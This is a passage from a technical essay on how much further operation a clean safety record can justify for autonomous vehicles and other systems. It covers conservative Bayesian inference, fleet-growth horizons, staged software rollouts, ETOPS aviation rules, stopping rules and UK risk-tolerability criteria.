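A faulty system might have any of many mishap rates, so s could take many values, but in the worst case it takes only one. Priors with the same average s give the clean past the same probability, so they differ only in the average of s^(1+k). Because the graph of s^(1+k) curves upwards, spreading s out raises this average, and concentrating s at one value gives the minimum. Strigini and Povyakalo prove this step with Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of powers.

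The whole of the remaining probability 1 − P therefore sits at a single value of s. By Bayes' theorem the chance of no mishap in the future period is

R = [P + (1 − P) s^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P) s]

It remains to find the worst s. If s is 1 the fault is harmless, and R is 1. If s is 0 the fault is so severe that the clean past has ruled it out, and R is 1 again. The minimum lies in between, as it did in the table of suspicions, and setting the derivative to zero gives

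(1 + k) P s^k + k (1 − P) s^(1+k) = P

With P = 0.9 and k = 5, the solution is s = 0.69. A fault of this size had a 69% chance of causing no mishap so far, so the clean record lowers the probability of a fault only from 10% to 7.1%. Over a future period five times as long, the same fault would have an 84% chance of causing at least one mishap. Multiplying 7.1% by 84% gives a 6% chance of a mishap, so R is 0.94, the figure that Bishop and colleagues report.

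The length of the past operation has dropped out, and only the ratio k matters. For a given P and a required probability of no mishap, the operator can thus go on for a fixed multiple of what the system has already done. Bishop and colleagues call this amount the confidence horizon. Their table gives the P that an assessor needs at the start. These are some of its rows:

| Further operation as a multiple of past operation | P needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
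|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.04 | 0.009 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

For a self-moving crane in a factory, with a P of 0.92 and a requirement of 95%, one year without mishaps justifies five more, and five such years justify the remaining twenty-five of a thirty-year working life. With a P of only 0.5, an assessor could approve about ten more weeks after the first year without mishaps. These periods assume a fixed number of machines, since a growing fleet would complete the same amount of operation sooner.

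In the top rows, P is nearly as high as the result, so someone who wants assurance for much more operation than has taken place must have been almost that confident before operation began. In the lower rows, operation without mishaps contributes far more to the result. This suits a restricted deployment, where the operator only needs to justify the next stage.

Strigini and Povyakalo use avionics software to illustrate what operation adds to P. A 90% probability that the software has no catastrophic fault would by itself satisfy the American rule that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure in the life of the aircraft type. But few people would accept the software if, in the remaining 10% of cases, a fault could cause such a failure on one flight in a hundred. About 300 flights without a failure are enough to reject a fault that frequent with 95% confidence. A short period of operation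 can therefore rule out the most frequent faults with reasonable confidence, while the long-run claim still depends on prior confidence in the software.

The prediction horizon depends on conditions that an operator can easily break. Future trips must resemble past ones, so a summer without mishaps doesn't support a prediction for winter, and a single test vehicle can't sample all the districts where a fleet will run. A software update may change the system enough that past trips no longer represent future ones. Mishaps must also be independent from trip to trip. Salako and Muhammad cite work in which small departures from independence significantly changed conservative results.

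The worst value of s is the worst only for this question. An assessor who reuses it to estimate something else, such as the average mishap rate, can be too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues give examples of this mistake, which is hard to spot because people regard the prior as conservative.

### Systems that cannot be perfect

Hardly anyone believes that a neural network that reads camera images has no dangerous faults, so P is close to zero for such a network. Bishop and colleagues therefore offer a weaker claim, "effective fault-freeness". The assessor now gives a probability P that the mishap rate is at most a very small bound b.

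Repeating the derivation with the probability P placed at b instead of at zero multiplies the earlier result by e^(−bF), where F is the further exposure. If bF is tiny, this factor is almost 1 and the result barely changes. Bishop and colleagues imagine a developer who is 80% confident that its test cars, which each drive 10,000 km a month, cause no more than one accident in 100 million km. For the first hundred car-months, the factor lowers the result by at most 1%, so the earlier table still applies. If the developer wants a 90% chance of no accident, one car-month without an accident is enough to justify three more.

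For the shuttles the factor matters more. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that their injury rate is at most 0.05 per million km, and has no idea what it is otherwise. After a clean year, the guaranteed chance of another is 0.951 × 0.974, or 93%. The assessor who was sure that bad shuttles would have a rate of 3.55 could have claimed 95%, so not knowing the rate for bad shuttles lowers the figure by only two percentage points. The guaranteed chance of five more clean years, however, is 0.779 × 0.940, or 73%, compared with 94% for a possibly perfect system.

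The factor also limits the guaranteed chance that the next year is clean to at most 95.1%, however many clean years the shuttles complete, because the calculation treats them as though their rate were exactly 0.05. Bishop and colleagues give a more extreme example. An assessor who starts with a bound of one mishap in a thousand demands will still predict one in a thousand after a billion clean demands, and they call that prediction neither useful nor credible. Only another kind of evidence, such as far more simulated driving or a proof of some safety property, can raise the limit by justifying a lower b or a higher P.

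Zhao and colleagues applied a prior of the same form to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Their assessor is 90% confident before any road testing that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. To become 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence is odds of 19 to 1, so the driving only has to multiply the odds by 2.1. In the worst case, the remaining 10% probability is all on the car being just slightly more dangerous than human drivers, which is the hardest possibility to tell apart from an acceptable car. In that case, 69 million clean miles provide the factor of 2.1. An assessor who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million clean miles. After 275 million clean miles,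 the car would pass the classical test at 95% confidence, but this second assessor would be guaranteed a confidence of only about 68%.

So the saving comes entirely from a very strong belief about a car that has not yet driven on a public road. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple safety subsystems, which engineers can verify by conventional means, might support this belief. That is doubtful for city traffic, given how much such a subsystem would need to perceive. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025) summed up the later research by saying that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it".

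### The objection to "probably perfect"

In the abstract of his lecture on bootstrapping, *SCSC Talk* (2022), the safety engineer Philip Koopman rejects schemes for public roads in which test miles without mishaps justify further miles, as well as schemes that start from a "probably perfect" system. He thinks both expose other road users to undue risk, and that phased releases of software updates have the same problem.

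Before the first trip there is no past operation to count, so the formula's guarantee for even one trip is P. If P is 0.9, the worst case allows a 10% chance that the first trip ends in a mishap. People on the early crossings bear this risk, and the argument includes no benefit to them in return. The worst case is plausible even for expensive, carefully checked systems. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket.

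It is also unclear where a figure like 0.9 would come from. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that a company could base it on a series of similar products that all proved fault-free, or on knowing roughly how many faults there were to begin with and what share its checks usually catch. They concede that few organisations have such records, and that even a long clean history can't show that an old product was free of faults. A company whose product depends on a newly trained network has even less evidence to use.

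Bishop and colleagues think a high P is plausible for simple machines in protected places, such as a factory crane or a mine truck with a simple emergency brake. For cars in open traffic, they offer only the weaker version, for an early period, and accept that a single mishap would destroy the confidence it provides. They answer the objection by arguing that nobody starts even a small trial without some prior confidence, so decision-makers who rely on it should state it and find out how little it may support.

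Koopman and Strigini returned to the subject in December 2025, this time to discuss Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, listed reasons why such figures may not apply to real fleets. Each software update, perhaps every week, can invalidate the evidence from earlier miles, as can any change in the surroundings. Companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline. An average rate can also hide negligent driving or a transfer of risk from one group to another. Strigini agreed that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong, but found the calculation useful because a safety claim that fails even when every past mile counts in full will certainly fail in practice.

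This is a good defence of using the arithmetic to refuse permission, but a weaker one of using it to grant permission. Koopman is more persuasive on the latter point, because no record of clean miles can justify the first mile. He proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead of on testing. An earlier essay, *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020), recommended basing the decision to deploy on a combination of testing, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture. An operator who follows this advice still has to decide how much further the fleet may go after one clean month. The confidence horizon is useful for that, provided the safety case has first justified P and made the early trips tolerable in some other way.

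An operator can restrict a first deployment by putting an attendant in each shuttle. A record without mishaps then reflects how the shuttle and the attendant performed together, so it is weak evidence of how the shuttle would have done alone. To find that out, the operator has to study the occasions when the attendant stepped in.

### Near misses as faster evidence

Accident counts measure harm after it has happened, so safety researchers call them lagging indicators. Leading indicators are signs of how safe a system is likely to be, such as near misses, violations of a safety margin, or disengagements, in which control passes from the automated system to a human driver. Some of these happen often enough to count within weeks, so developers can gather evidence about safety without waiting for accidents.

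Suppose shuttles have a hundred near misses for every injury. The human baseline of 0.1 injuries per million km then corresponds to 10 near misses per million km. If the shuttles log four near misses and no injuries in their first year, over a million kilometres, the 95% upper bound on their near-miss rate is 9.2 per million km. Dividing by a hundred gives an upper bound of 0.092 on the injury rate, just under the baseline. Counting only injuries, it would take about thirty injury-free years at the same annual distance to bring the upper bound down to the baseline.

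These conclusions depend on the ratio of near misses to injuries. If the shuttles have ten near misses for every injury, the same log only supports an upper bound of 0.92 on their injury rate, nine times the baseline. Measuring the ratio directly means waiting for injuries, which the operator hoped to avoid. Using the ratio for human drivers is risky because machines may fail in other ways. For example, a driver who notices a pedestrian late usually brakes late, often resulting in a near miss, but a network that never detects the pedestrian doesn't brake at all.

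Physical reasoning can help establish the ratio for a particular system and operating domain. For example, an engineer who knows the speed and distance can calculate whether a vehicle that failed to brake would have hit someone, and how hard. The operator also has to show that the log is complete, because a trip with an unnoticed missed detection looks uneventful. Near misses are more useful for deciding whether to stop a service than whether to expand it. A sudden rise in near misses is reason enough to withdraw the shuttles and investigate, even if nobody knows the exact ratio.

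Disengagement counts are convenient but can mislead about safety. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's published disengagements to forecast later ones, and found the forecasts helpful for planning tests. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues explain why nobody should use disengagements to judge safety. Nervous drivers take over when there is no danger, and inattentive drivers miss dangers that pass without harm by luck. As the software improves, drivers trust it more and watch it less, so the count can fall partly because they have stopped noticing problems. A company that regulators judge by disengagements also has a reason to discourage drivers from taking over.

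Another weakness of a falling trend in failures is that it describes past versions of the software. If the latest update made the system worse, a forecast based on the trend won't reflect this until failures start to occur sooner than predicted. The trend has had the least time to cover the version now on the road, which is the one an assessor cares about most.

Even deciding whether an event was a near miss can take judgement. If a safety monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a collision or been unnecessary. The outcome doesn't show which, because the braking changed what happened next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* explains that analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and sometimes how other road users would have reacted. They can do this by replaying the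 recorded sensor data in a simulator, but the answer then depends on the simulator.

The same paper warns about logs that record only that a monitor made an error, and not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. This makes no difference to the conservative calculation until the first error, but after that it can make the assessor dangerously optimistic. Suppose the evidence is compatible with a good monitor that almost never misses a danger and whose errors are nearly all needless braking. One missed danger is then strong evidence that the monitor is not a good one, and in the worst case no amount of later success restores the lost confidence. An assessor who sees only "one error" can't rule out a harmless false alarm, and so becomes confident again after a finite run of successes, even though the full record would not justify that confidence. An operator who plans to rely on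 near misses should therefore log the type of every error from the first day, with enough sensor data to replay it.

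## How fast operation may grow and when it must stop

The confidence horizon is an amount of operation, but companies and regulators plan in calendar time. If a fleet has run for 120 vehicle-months without a mishap and its record justifies five times that amount of further operation, the operator may run it for another 600 vehicle-months. That would take ten years with five vehicles and six months with a hundred.

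### From vehicle-months to calendar time

Bishop and colleagues show how to convert k, the multiple of past operation that the record justifies, into a time horizon for different patterns of growth. If the fleet stays the same size, as with the factory crane, the horizon is k times the period already completed.

If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the size of the fleet is proportional to the time t since production began, and its total operation is proportional to t². The horizon ends when the total has reached k + 1 times its present value. If that takes a further time h, then

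(t + h)² = (k + 1) t²

h = (√(k + 1) − 1) t

With k = 5, h is 1.45t, so a year without a mishap justifies about seventeen more months instead of five more years. The production rate cancels out if it has been constant from the start, but raising it midway shortens the horizon. If the company quadruples production after five years, the horizon immediately drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes three years to recover.

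Many companies hope to grow faster than this. If a fleet keeps doubling at regular intervals, its total operation soon doubles at the same pace and reaches k + 1 times its present value after log₂(k + 1) doublings. The horizon therefore stops lengthening in calendar time. With k = 5, a fleet that doubles every six months will always be about fifteen and a half months from the end of its horizon, however many years it has run without a mishap.

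| Value of k | Constant fleet, as a multiple of time so far | Fleet growing at a constant rate, as a multiple of time so far | Fleet that keeps doubling, in doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.32 | 3.46 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.45 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The horizon also gives the operator time to act. A town that would need nine months to buy back its buses shouldn't let the horizon of its shuttles fall below nine months.

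### A site vehicle and a road vehicle

One of the two cases Bishop and colleagues work through is a vehicle for a closed site, such as a heavy truck in a mine. Its k is 5, the same as the crane's. Five trucks run for 24 months without a mishap, a total of 120 vehicle-months, which justifies five times as many again, or 600 more.

Production then starts at ten trucks a month. After s months the fleet has 5 + 10s trucks and has added 5s + 5s² vehicle-months, which reaches 600 in a little over ten months. The horizon has fallen from ten years to a little over ten months, although the truck has not changed.

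If the company finds ten months too short, it can build three trucks a month for the first year and ten a month after that. The horizon then never drops below 15.4 months. It is shortest five or six months after production starts, because the planned increase then comes well before the horizon ends. The slower start leaves the company with 41 trucks at the end of the first year instead of 125.

The other case is the self-driving test car described earlier. There, k was 3, given 80% confidence in a rate of at most one accident in 100 million km and a required 90% chance of no accident in each stage. One test car drives for a month, then three cars drive for a month. The record of four car-months would allow twelve more, but the company runs only nine cars in the third month. That brings the record to 13 car-months and the horizon to 39 car-months, which nine cars would use up in 4.3 months.

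At the fastest permitted pace, the record would quadruple at every stage, from 1 car-month to 4, 16 and 64. The next stage would take it past 100 car-months, where the approximation behind k = 3 begins to fail. The method can therefore guide the first few expansions of a test fleet, but not the whole expansion of a road vehicle to mass sale.

### The risk of a stage and the risk of the programme

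A 90% chance of no accident applies to a single stage, so the chance over several stages is lower. If each stage has a 90% chance of avoiding an accident, given that the earlier stages did, the chance of completing three stages without one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. For ten stages, it is about 35%.

The prior sometimes supports a stronger guarantee than 73%. An assessor who is 80% confident that a system is perfect can promise at least an 80% chance of no mishap over its whole life, through any number of stages, because a perfect system never has one. The 73% is lower because the assessor assumes the worst size of fault for each stage separately, while a real system has the same fault throughout. A fault frequent enough to threaten the first stage will probably appear there, and one rare enough to stay hidden until the tenth posed little threat in the first.

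A guarantee can cover a system's whole life only if the system might be perfect. For the road vehicle, the 80% is confidence that the accident rate is no higher than a low limit. A car with a rate exactly at that limit has a 37% chance of driving 100 million km without an accident, so the guarantee over that distance falls to 0.8 × 0.37, or about 30%.

An authority that cares about the whole restricted period should therefore set a risk limit for the period and divide it among the stages. To keep the chance of a mishap over three stages to 10%, it would have to require a 96.5% chance of success in each. With a prior of 0.8, this lowers k from 3 to about 0.5, so three stages multiply the record by less than 4 instead of by 64.

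### How software companies size the next stage

Internet companies make this kind of decision constantly, with much less at stake, and have automated it. They switch a new feature on for a small random share of users and compare them with a control group that doesn't have it. If nothing looks wrong, they extend it to more people. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a method from the ride-hailing company Uber that sizes each stage by its risk:

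1. The developer chooses a loss C to avoid, such as 1,000 lost orders, and an acceptable chance of reaching it, such as 10%.
2. The feature goes to perhaps 1% of users, with a control group of the same size.
3. The software combines a prior with the data to estimate the feature's average effect per user, m, and the uncertainty of that estimate, s. A harmful feature has a negative m.
4. It calculates the largest total number of users, N, for which the chance of losing C or more is still 10%. For a bell-shaped distribution, N = C / (1.28s − m).
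5. Subtracting the users who already have the feature gives the size of the next stage.

If the estimated effect is zero and s is 0.02 orders per user, N is about 39,000. If more data reduces s to 0.005 and the estimate stays at zero, N rises to 156,000. If the estimate were instead a loss of 0.01 orders per user, with s still at 0.005, N would be 61,000.

A separate test checks for harm every hour, and the developer or the system can withdraw the feature if the test finds any. Otherwise the share of users with the feature never goes down. The formula raises that share to half at most, and the final step to all users requires enough data to detect the smallest effect the developer cares about.

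Zhao and colleagues tested the risk-based method on real Uber data with an artificial fault added. Losses exceeded the limit in 12% of trials, close to the intended 10%, compared with 22% under a fixed timetable of 1%, 10%, 20% and 50% of users. The risk-based method also found the fault sooner, after an average of 44 hours instead of 52. But the 10% chance applies separately to each stage, so the total chance of exceeding the limit can be higher over a long release.

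Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, remove this weakness by giving the whole release one risk budget:

1. The company sets a maximum total loss B and an acceptable chance δ of exceeding it.
2. It divides δ among the stages, giving stage t a share Δₜ, so that (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…(1 − Δₜ) never falls below 1 − δ. With δ at 5% and ten equal stages, each share is about 0.5%.
3. Before each stage, the software estimates how much of the budget the release has used. Nobody can observe what users with the feature would have done without it, so the estimate relies on the control group.
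4. The software picks the largest number of users for which the chance of overspending by the end of the stage is at most Δₜ. If even one user is too many, nobody gets the feature in that stage.

The proof multiplies probabilities, as with the three stages above. If the budget is intact after one stage, the probability that it is still intact after the next is at least 1 − Δₜ. The product of these terms is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the budget stays intact for the whole release.

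The company can also hold back some of the budget, for instance by letting the first five stages use only 400 of the 500 units. In simulations of a feature that was harmful at first and later improved, this made growth faster overall because enough budget remained when the feature became good.

In simulations of several kinds of release, with 5,000 runs of each and δ at 5%, losses exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time. The method failed when the feature became steadily worse, because it predicts each stage from the earlier ones. This is a serious limitation for restricted deployment, because an operator who starts with the easiest streets or patients makes the task harder with every expansion.

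Li and colleagues also looked at a six-stage release at LinkedIn, where staff had chosen the schedule without setting a budget. The schedule roughly matched what the method would have produced with a budget of 1,500 units, of which only 400 were available early on. A safety reviewer could use the same comparison to estimate how much risk a company's growth plan implies when the company has not stated a figure.

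### When the loss is an injury

Uber's formula fails if it is used to limit injuries instead of lost orders. Every user either orders or doesn't, so a few thousand users give a usable average and spread. But if nobody is injured in the first stage, every outcome is zero, and so are the estimated effect and spread. The formula then divides C by zero and allows unlimited growth. A budget for injuries has to allow for harm that the record is too short to reveal, as conservative inference does.

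For example, the shuttles from the earlier examples have a 90% chance of being good, with 0.05 injuries per million km, and a 10% chance of being bad. Suppose the town accepts 0.8 expected injuries over the whole restricted period. If bad shuttles cause 3.55 injuries per million km, the first million km use up 0.4 of the 0.8 expected injuries. After a year without injuries, the expected rate is at most 0.09 per million km, whatever the rate for bad shuttles, so the remaining 0.4 allows about 4.5 million km more.

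This calculation treats the first 0.4 as used up even though nobody was hurt. Li and colleagues count estimated losses instead, so a stage that goes well leaves the budget nearly intact, and a profitable feature adds to it. Applied to injuries, their method would let the operator impose the same 0.4 on the public repeatedly, as long as nobody was hurt. The stricter accounting is fairer because the people who crossed the road in the first year did bear a risk.

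Software companies can also wait for faults to appear in use, because switching off a feature ends most of the damage. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that restoring an earlier configuration can't undo an irreversible action. Withdrawing a vehicle doesn't help the people it has already hit, so preventing harm depends more on the limit set for each stage.

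### Twin-engine airliners

Aviation has long widened operation as evidence came in. If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails, the other has to carry it to an airport. From 1953, American rules kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at their one-engine speed, unless the regulator allowed an exception. As engines improved, the FAA raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985, 180 in 1988, and 207 for the North Pacific in 2000. Flights beyond the 60-minute limit are known as ETOPS, for extended operations.

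Both the aircraft and the airline need a service record. The design rules in FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* normally require 250,000 engine-hours of service by the world fleet with the same combination of aircraft and engine. The 12-month average rate of in-flight engine shutdowns must also be low enough for the distance requested. Under FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), an airline seeking approval this way needs 12 months' experience with the aircraft before it may fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and then 12 months at that distance before it may fly up to 180 minutes away.

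Airlines must keep counting after approval. CustomsMobile's *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS*, an unofficial copy of the current operating rule, gives the threshold rates that require an airline to review its whole operation and report to the FAA within 30 days.

| Maximum time from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours allowed for approval, world fleet | Rate above which an airline must review its operation |
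|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An aircraft approved for 120 minutes with a rate above 0.02 also needs a list of corrective actions that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

A risk model in FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) helps explain why a modest improvement in engines justified a large increase in distance. In the model, the risk of losing both engines is proportional to the length of the route, the average distance to an airport and the square of the shutdown rate. The rate is squared because two engines have to fail. Cutting it from 0.05 to 0.02 divides the square by 6.25, while going from 120 to 180 minutes multiplies the distance by 1.5. On a route of the same length, the modelled risk falls by about three quarters even though the aircraft flies further from an airport.

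The regulators counted single engine shutdowns, which an airliner normally survives, so they did not have to wait for crashes. These shutdowns are in effect near misses with a firm physical link to the disaster. The minimum record still provides little evidence. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, the fleet would have five shutdowns in 250,000 hours, which is compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate as high as 0.042, but the rule uses only the observed rate.

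Squaring the rate is valid only if the engines fail independently. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines removes that independence. The operating rule therefore restricts work on matching critical systems during one visit. If an airline can't avoid such work, it must use different technicians or have a second qualified person supervise, and then test the result.

The requirement for experience has since loosened. The FAA developed a faster route that let an airline start without any experience of the particular aircraft if it could prove its procedures in other ways, and most later approvals used it. Manufacturers can also replace the 250,000 hours with analysis, ground tests and demonstration flights that include long diversions on one engine. This is possible because engineers can usually find out why an engine stopped and correct the cause. Developers can seldom do this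 when a neural network fails, so the early approvals, which were based on service records, are a better model for machine learning than the later ones.

### After the first mishap

A mishap shows that the system is not perfect, so the probability placed on perfection drops to zero and the simple version of the confidence horizon no longer gives any guarantee. Bishop and colleagues think losing the guarantee is reasonable early on, because a car that meets a target of one serious accident in 100 million km has only a 0.1% chance of such an accident in its first 100,000 km.

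Later, the same reaction is too severe. A car that just meets the target has a 10% chance of an accident within about 10 million km and a 50% chance within 70 million km. After an accident, the assessor has to judge whether the car meets the target and was unlucky, or falls short of it and had been lucky until then.

The timing of the first injury helps show whether the shuttles are bad, with a rate of 3.55 injuries per million km. If they injure someone at the end of their first month, the chance that they are bad rises from 10% to 85%. If the first injury comes at the end of the first year, the chance rises only to 19%, because bad shuttles would probably have hurt someone much earlier. Even then, their expected rate is 0.72 injuries per million km, seven times the human baseline. If the operator kept driving them, that rate would return to the baseline only after another 800,000 km without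 an injury, and about 0.6 injuries would be expected over that distance. The operator should stop in both cases and investigate, which puts nobody at risk.

Zhao and colleagues, who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem, extended conservative inference to records that include failures. They imagine a company whose car has killed someone. The company blames bad luck, changes nothing and asks to keep testing. Before the death, the company could use a strong prior and 69 million miles without a death to claim that the car was at least as safe as human drivers. By their formula, it would now need about 1.5 billion more miles without a death to make the same claim.

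The figure is so large because, in the worst case, a good car is assumed to be as safe as anyone thinks possible, with one death in a million billion miles. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that this car is not one of them. If the limit were one death in a thousand billion miles, the company would need to drive about 850 million more miles. Nobody can measure rates that low, so the exact requirement is not very reliable, but either distance is too great for more test driving to be a practical way to restore confidence.

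Most companies would try to repair the fault. Bishop and colleagues cite a result that the total number of accidents stays bounded if each accident or near miss leads, with some probability, to the removal of its cause. They warn that this may not hold for machine learning, because the failure rate might rise and fall after repairs without lasting improvement.

### Rules written in advance

The operator should write the stopping rule before the first trip, as the example of the company that blamed bad luck shows. After an injury, people with money and reputations at stake can usually find a reason not to count it, such as a cyclist who swerved or a software version no longer in use. The rule should state which events count, how many of them stop the service, who gives the order and what evidence would allow a restart.

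The rule for restarting the count matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a town lets its shuttle service expand after a million kilometres without an injury, and the count restarts whenever somebody is hurt. A service that causes one injury per million kilometres on average has a 37% chance of passing at the first attempt. If the number of restarts is unlimited, it is certain to pass eventually, after injuring 1.7 people on average.

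Lonkar proposes strict rules of this kind for AI agents that modify their own prompts, tools or memory. Before the test, the developer sets the required improvement and the allowed losses. The developer then freezes the new version and tests it on fresh data. Anyone who uses the results to adjust the version needs new data for the next test. For abilities that must not decline, Lonkar compares the new version with a fixed reference version. If each update were compared only with the one before it and allowed a 1% loss, ten updates could pass and together lose about 10%.

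### Looking at the data more than once

An operator should check the record often, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look at the end. Each additional look gives random variation another chance to cross the threshold and cause a false alarm. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm at one look has about a 14% chance if the operator repeats it at five evenly spaced points, and about 25% at twenty.

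Sequential tests allow for this. The version used by Zhao and colleagues at Uber continually updates a ratio, which is how well the data fit a range of possible effects divided by how well they fit no effect. The ratio starts at 1. If the feature has no effect, the ratio's average stays at 1 however long the test runs, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. The company can therefore check every hour and raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 20. In Uber's trials with no real difference between the groups, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

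For the shuttles, the ratio compares a rate of 3.55 injuries per million km with a rate of 0.05. After n injuries in T million km, the ratio is 71ⁿ × e^(−3.5T). It reaches 20 if the first injury occurs within about 360,000 km or the second within 1.58 million km. Shuttles with the lower injury rate would have at most a 5% chance of ever setting off the alarm.

But this rule would let the shuttles keep running after a first injury at 500,000 km, when the chance that they are bad is 58%. The test interrupts a service only when there is strong evidence of harm. That makes sense for an app, where a false alarm wastes money and stopping a little late does little harm. On a road, any injury should pause the service. Sequential tests are better suited to near misses, which are common enough that even good shuttles will sometimes have an unusually high number in a week.

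## When a temporary rise in risk can be tolerated

An operator can use a risk budget to work out how fast to grow, but someone has to decide how large the budget should be. The town in the earlier example accepted 0.8 expected injuries from its shuttles and would not have accepted 8, but it could not have derived that limit from the arithmetic.

Regulators of airliners and nuclear plants regularly decide whether to tolerate a temporary rise in risk, because aircraft develop faults and reactors need repairs. Between them, they consider the total excess harm over the period, the highest rate at any moment, the risk to the most exposed people, and whether anyone could reasonably have reduced the risk further. A deployment can pass one of these tests and fail another.

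### Total excess harm

The sum used earlier for the excess harm in one year becomes an integral when the fleet and its mishap rate change over time:

excess harm = ∫ exposure(t) × [new rate(t) − baseline rate(t)] dt

Here exposure(t) is the distance the fleet covers per year at time t, and the integral runs from the first day of the restricted period to the last. The formula counts all injuries equally, as the shuttle example did.

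In their first year the shuttles drive 1 million km at 0.4 injuries per million km, against a baseline of 0.1, so the excess is 0.3 injuries. Suppose that in the second year engineers halve the rate to 0.2 while the operator doubles the distance. That year adds another 0.2 excess injuries. The excess has fallen by two thirds per kilometre but by only one third for the year, because the fleet drives more.

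If the rate drops below the baseline in the third year, the integral starts to shrink. Whether preventing injuries later can make up for the earlier ones is a separate question, so it is safer to stop the calculation when the new rate reaches the baseline. The restricted period then adds 0.5 expected injuries.

### Why the peak needs its own limit

The integral multiplies a rate by an amount of operation, so almost any rate looks acceptable over a short enough period. Suppose a faulty update makes the shuttles a hundred times as dangerous as human drivers for one week, and exactly as safe afterwards. In that week they cover about 19,000 km at 10 injuries per million km, which adds 0.19 injuries. Running at four times the baseline for a whole year would add more, at 0.3 injuries.

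Averaging obscures the risk during that week even more. The shuttles' rate is 2.9 times the baseline over the year, but only 19% above it over ten years. An operator who is allowed to choose the averaging period can therefore make the increase look about as small as they like.

The people who used the crossings that week still faced a hundred times the usual danger on each crossing, and the quiet week that followed did nothing to reduce it. A limit on the peak rate protects people in that position.

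### Who carries the risk

A small total harm can also fall on very few people. Suppose 1,000 people share the shuttle route, a million share the roads the unrestricted fleet uses, and 2% of injuries are fatal.

| | Twenty shuttles | Fleet on all roads |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths in a year | 0.008 | 1 |
| Expected with human drivers | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| People sharing the risk | 1,000 | 1 million |
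| Yearly chance of death for each person | 8 in a million | 1 in a million |
| The same with human drivers | 2 in a million | 0.2 in a million |

The restrictions cut the collective risk of death by a factor of 125. But they raise the individual risk, the yearly chance that an exposed person dies, by a factor of eight, because the remaining risk falls on far fewer people.

British regulators sort individual risks into three regions, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (reissued in October 2025) calls unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A tolerable risk is one that society is willing to live with in return for a benefit. The scheme comes from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace-safety regulator, which put figures on the boundaries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For members of the public, a yearly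 chance of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000.

At 8 in a million, the individual risk from the shuttles is in the tolerable region, at less than a tenth of the upper limit. The risk from the fleet is lower still, on the boundary of the broadly acceptable region. So a regulator who looked only at individual risk would prefer a fleet expected to kill one person every year to a shuttle service expected to kill one every 125 years. The individual test can rule out a deployment that puts too much risk on a few people, but it can't show that a deployment is worthwhile, so regulators have to use it alongside the test of total harm.

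The figure of 8 in a million also assumes that the 1,000 people share the risk equally. If 50 of them live beside the route and bear half of it, each has a yearly risk of 80 in a million, close to the limit. An assessor should calculate individual risk for such a group rather than for the average resident.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A tolerable risk must still be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This legal duty is separate from the three regions. ONR notes that a risk can be broadly acceptable before anyone has shown that it is ALARP, and can remain unacceptable after the operator has done everything the duty requires.

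Under case law going back to 1949, an operator may refuse a further safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. ONR reduces this test to asking what more the operator could do and why it shouldn't. Lost profit counts as a cost, but the operator's ability to pay is irrelevant.

No court has fixed how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. ONR cites suggestions that John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, made at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. For risks to the public, he proposed a factor of about two where the risk is low and about ten where it is higher.

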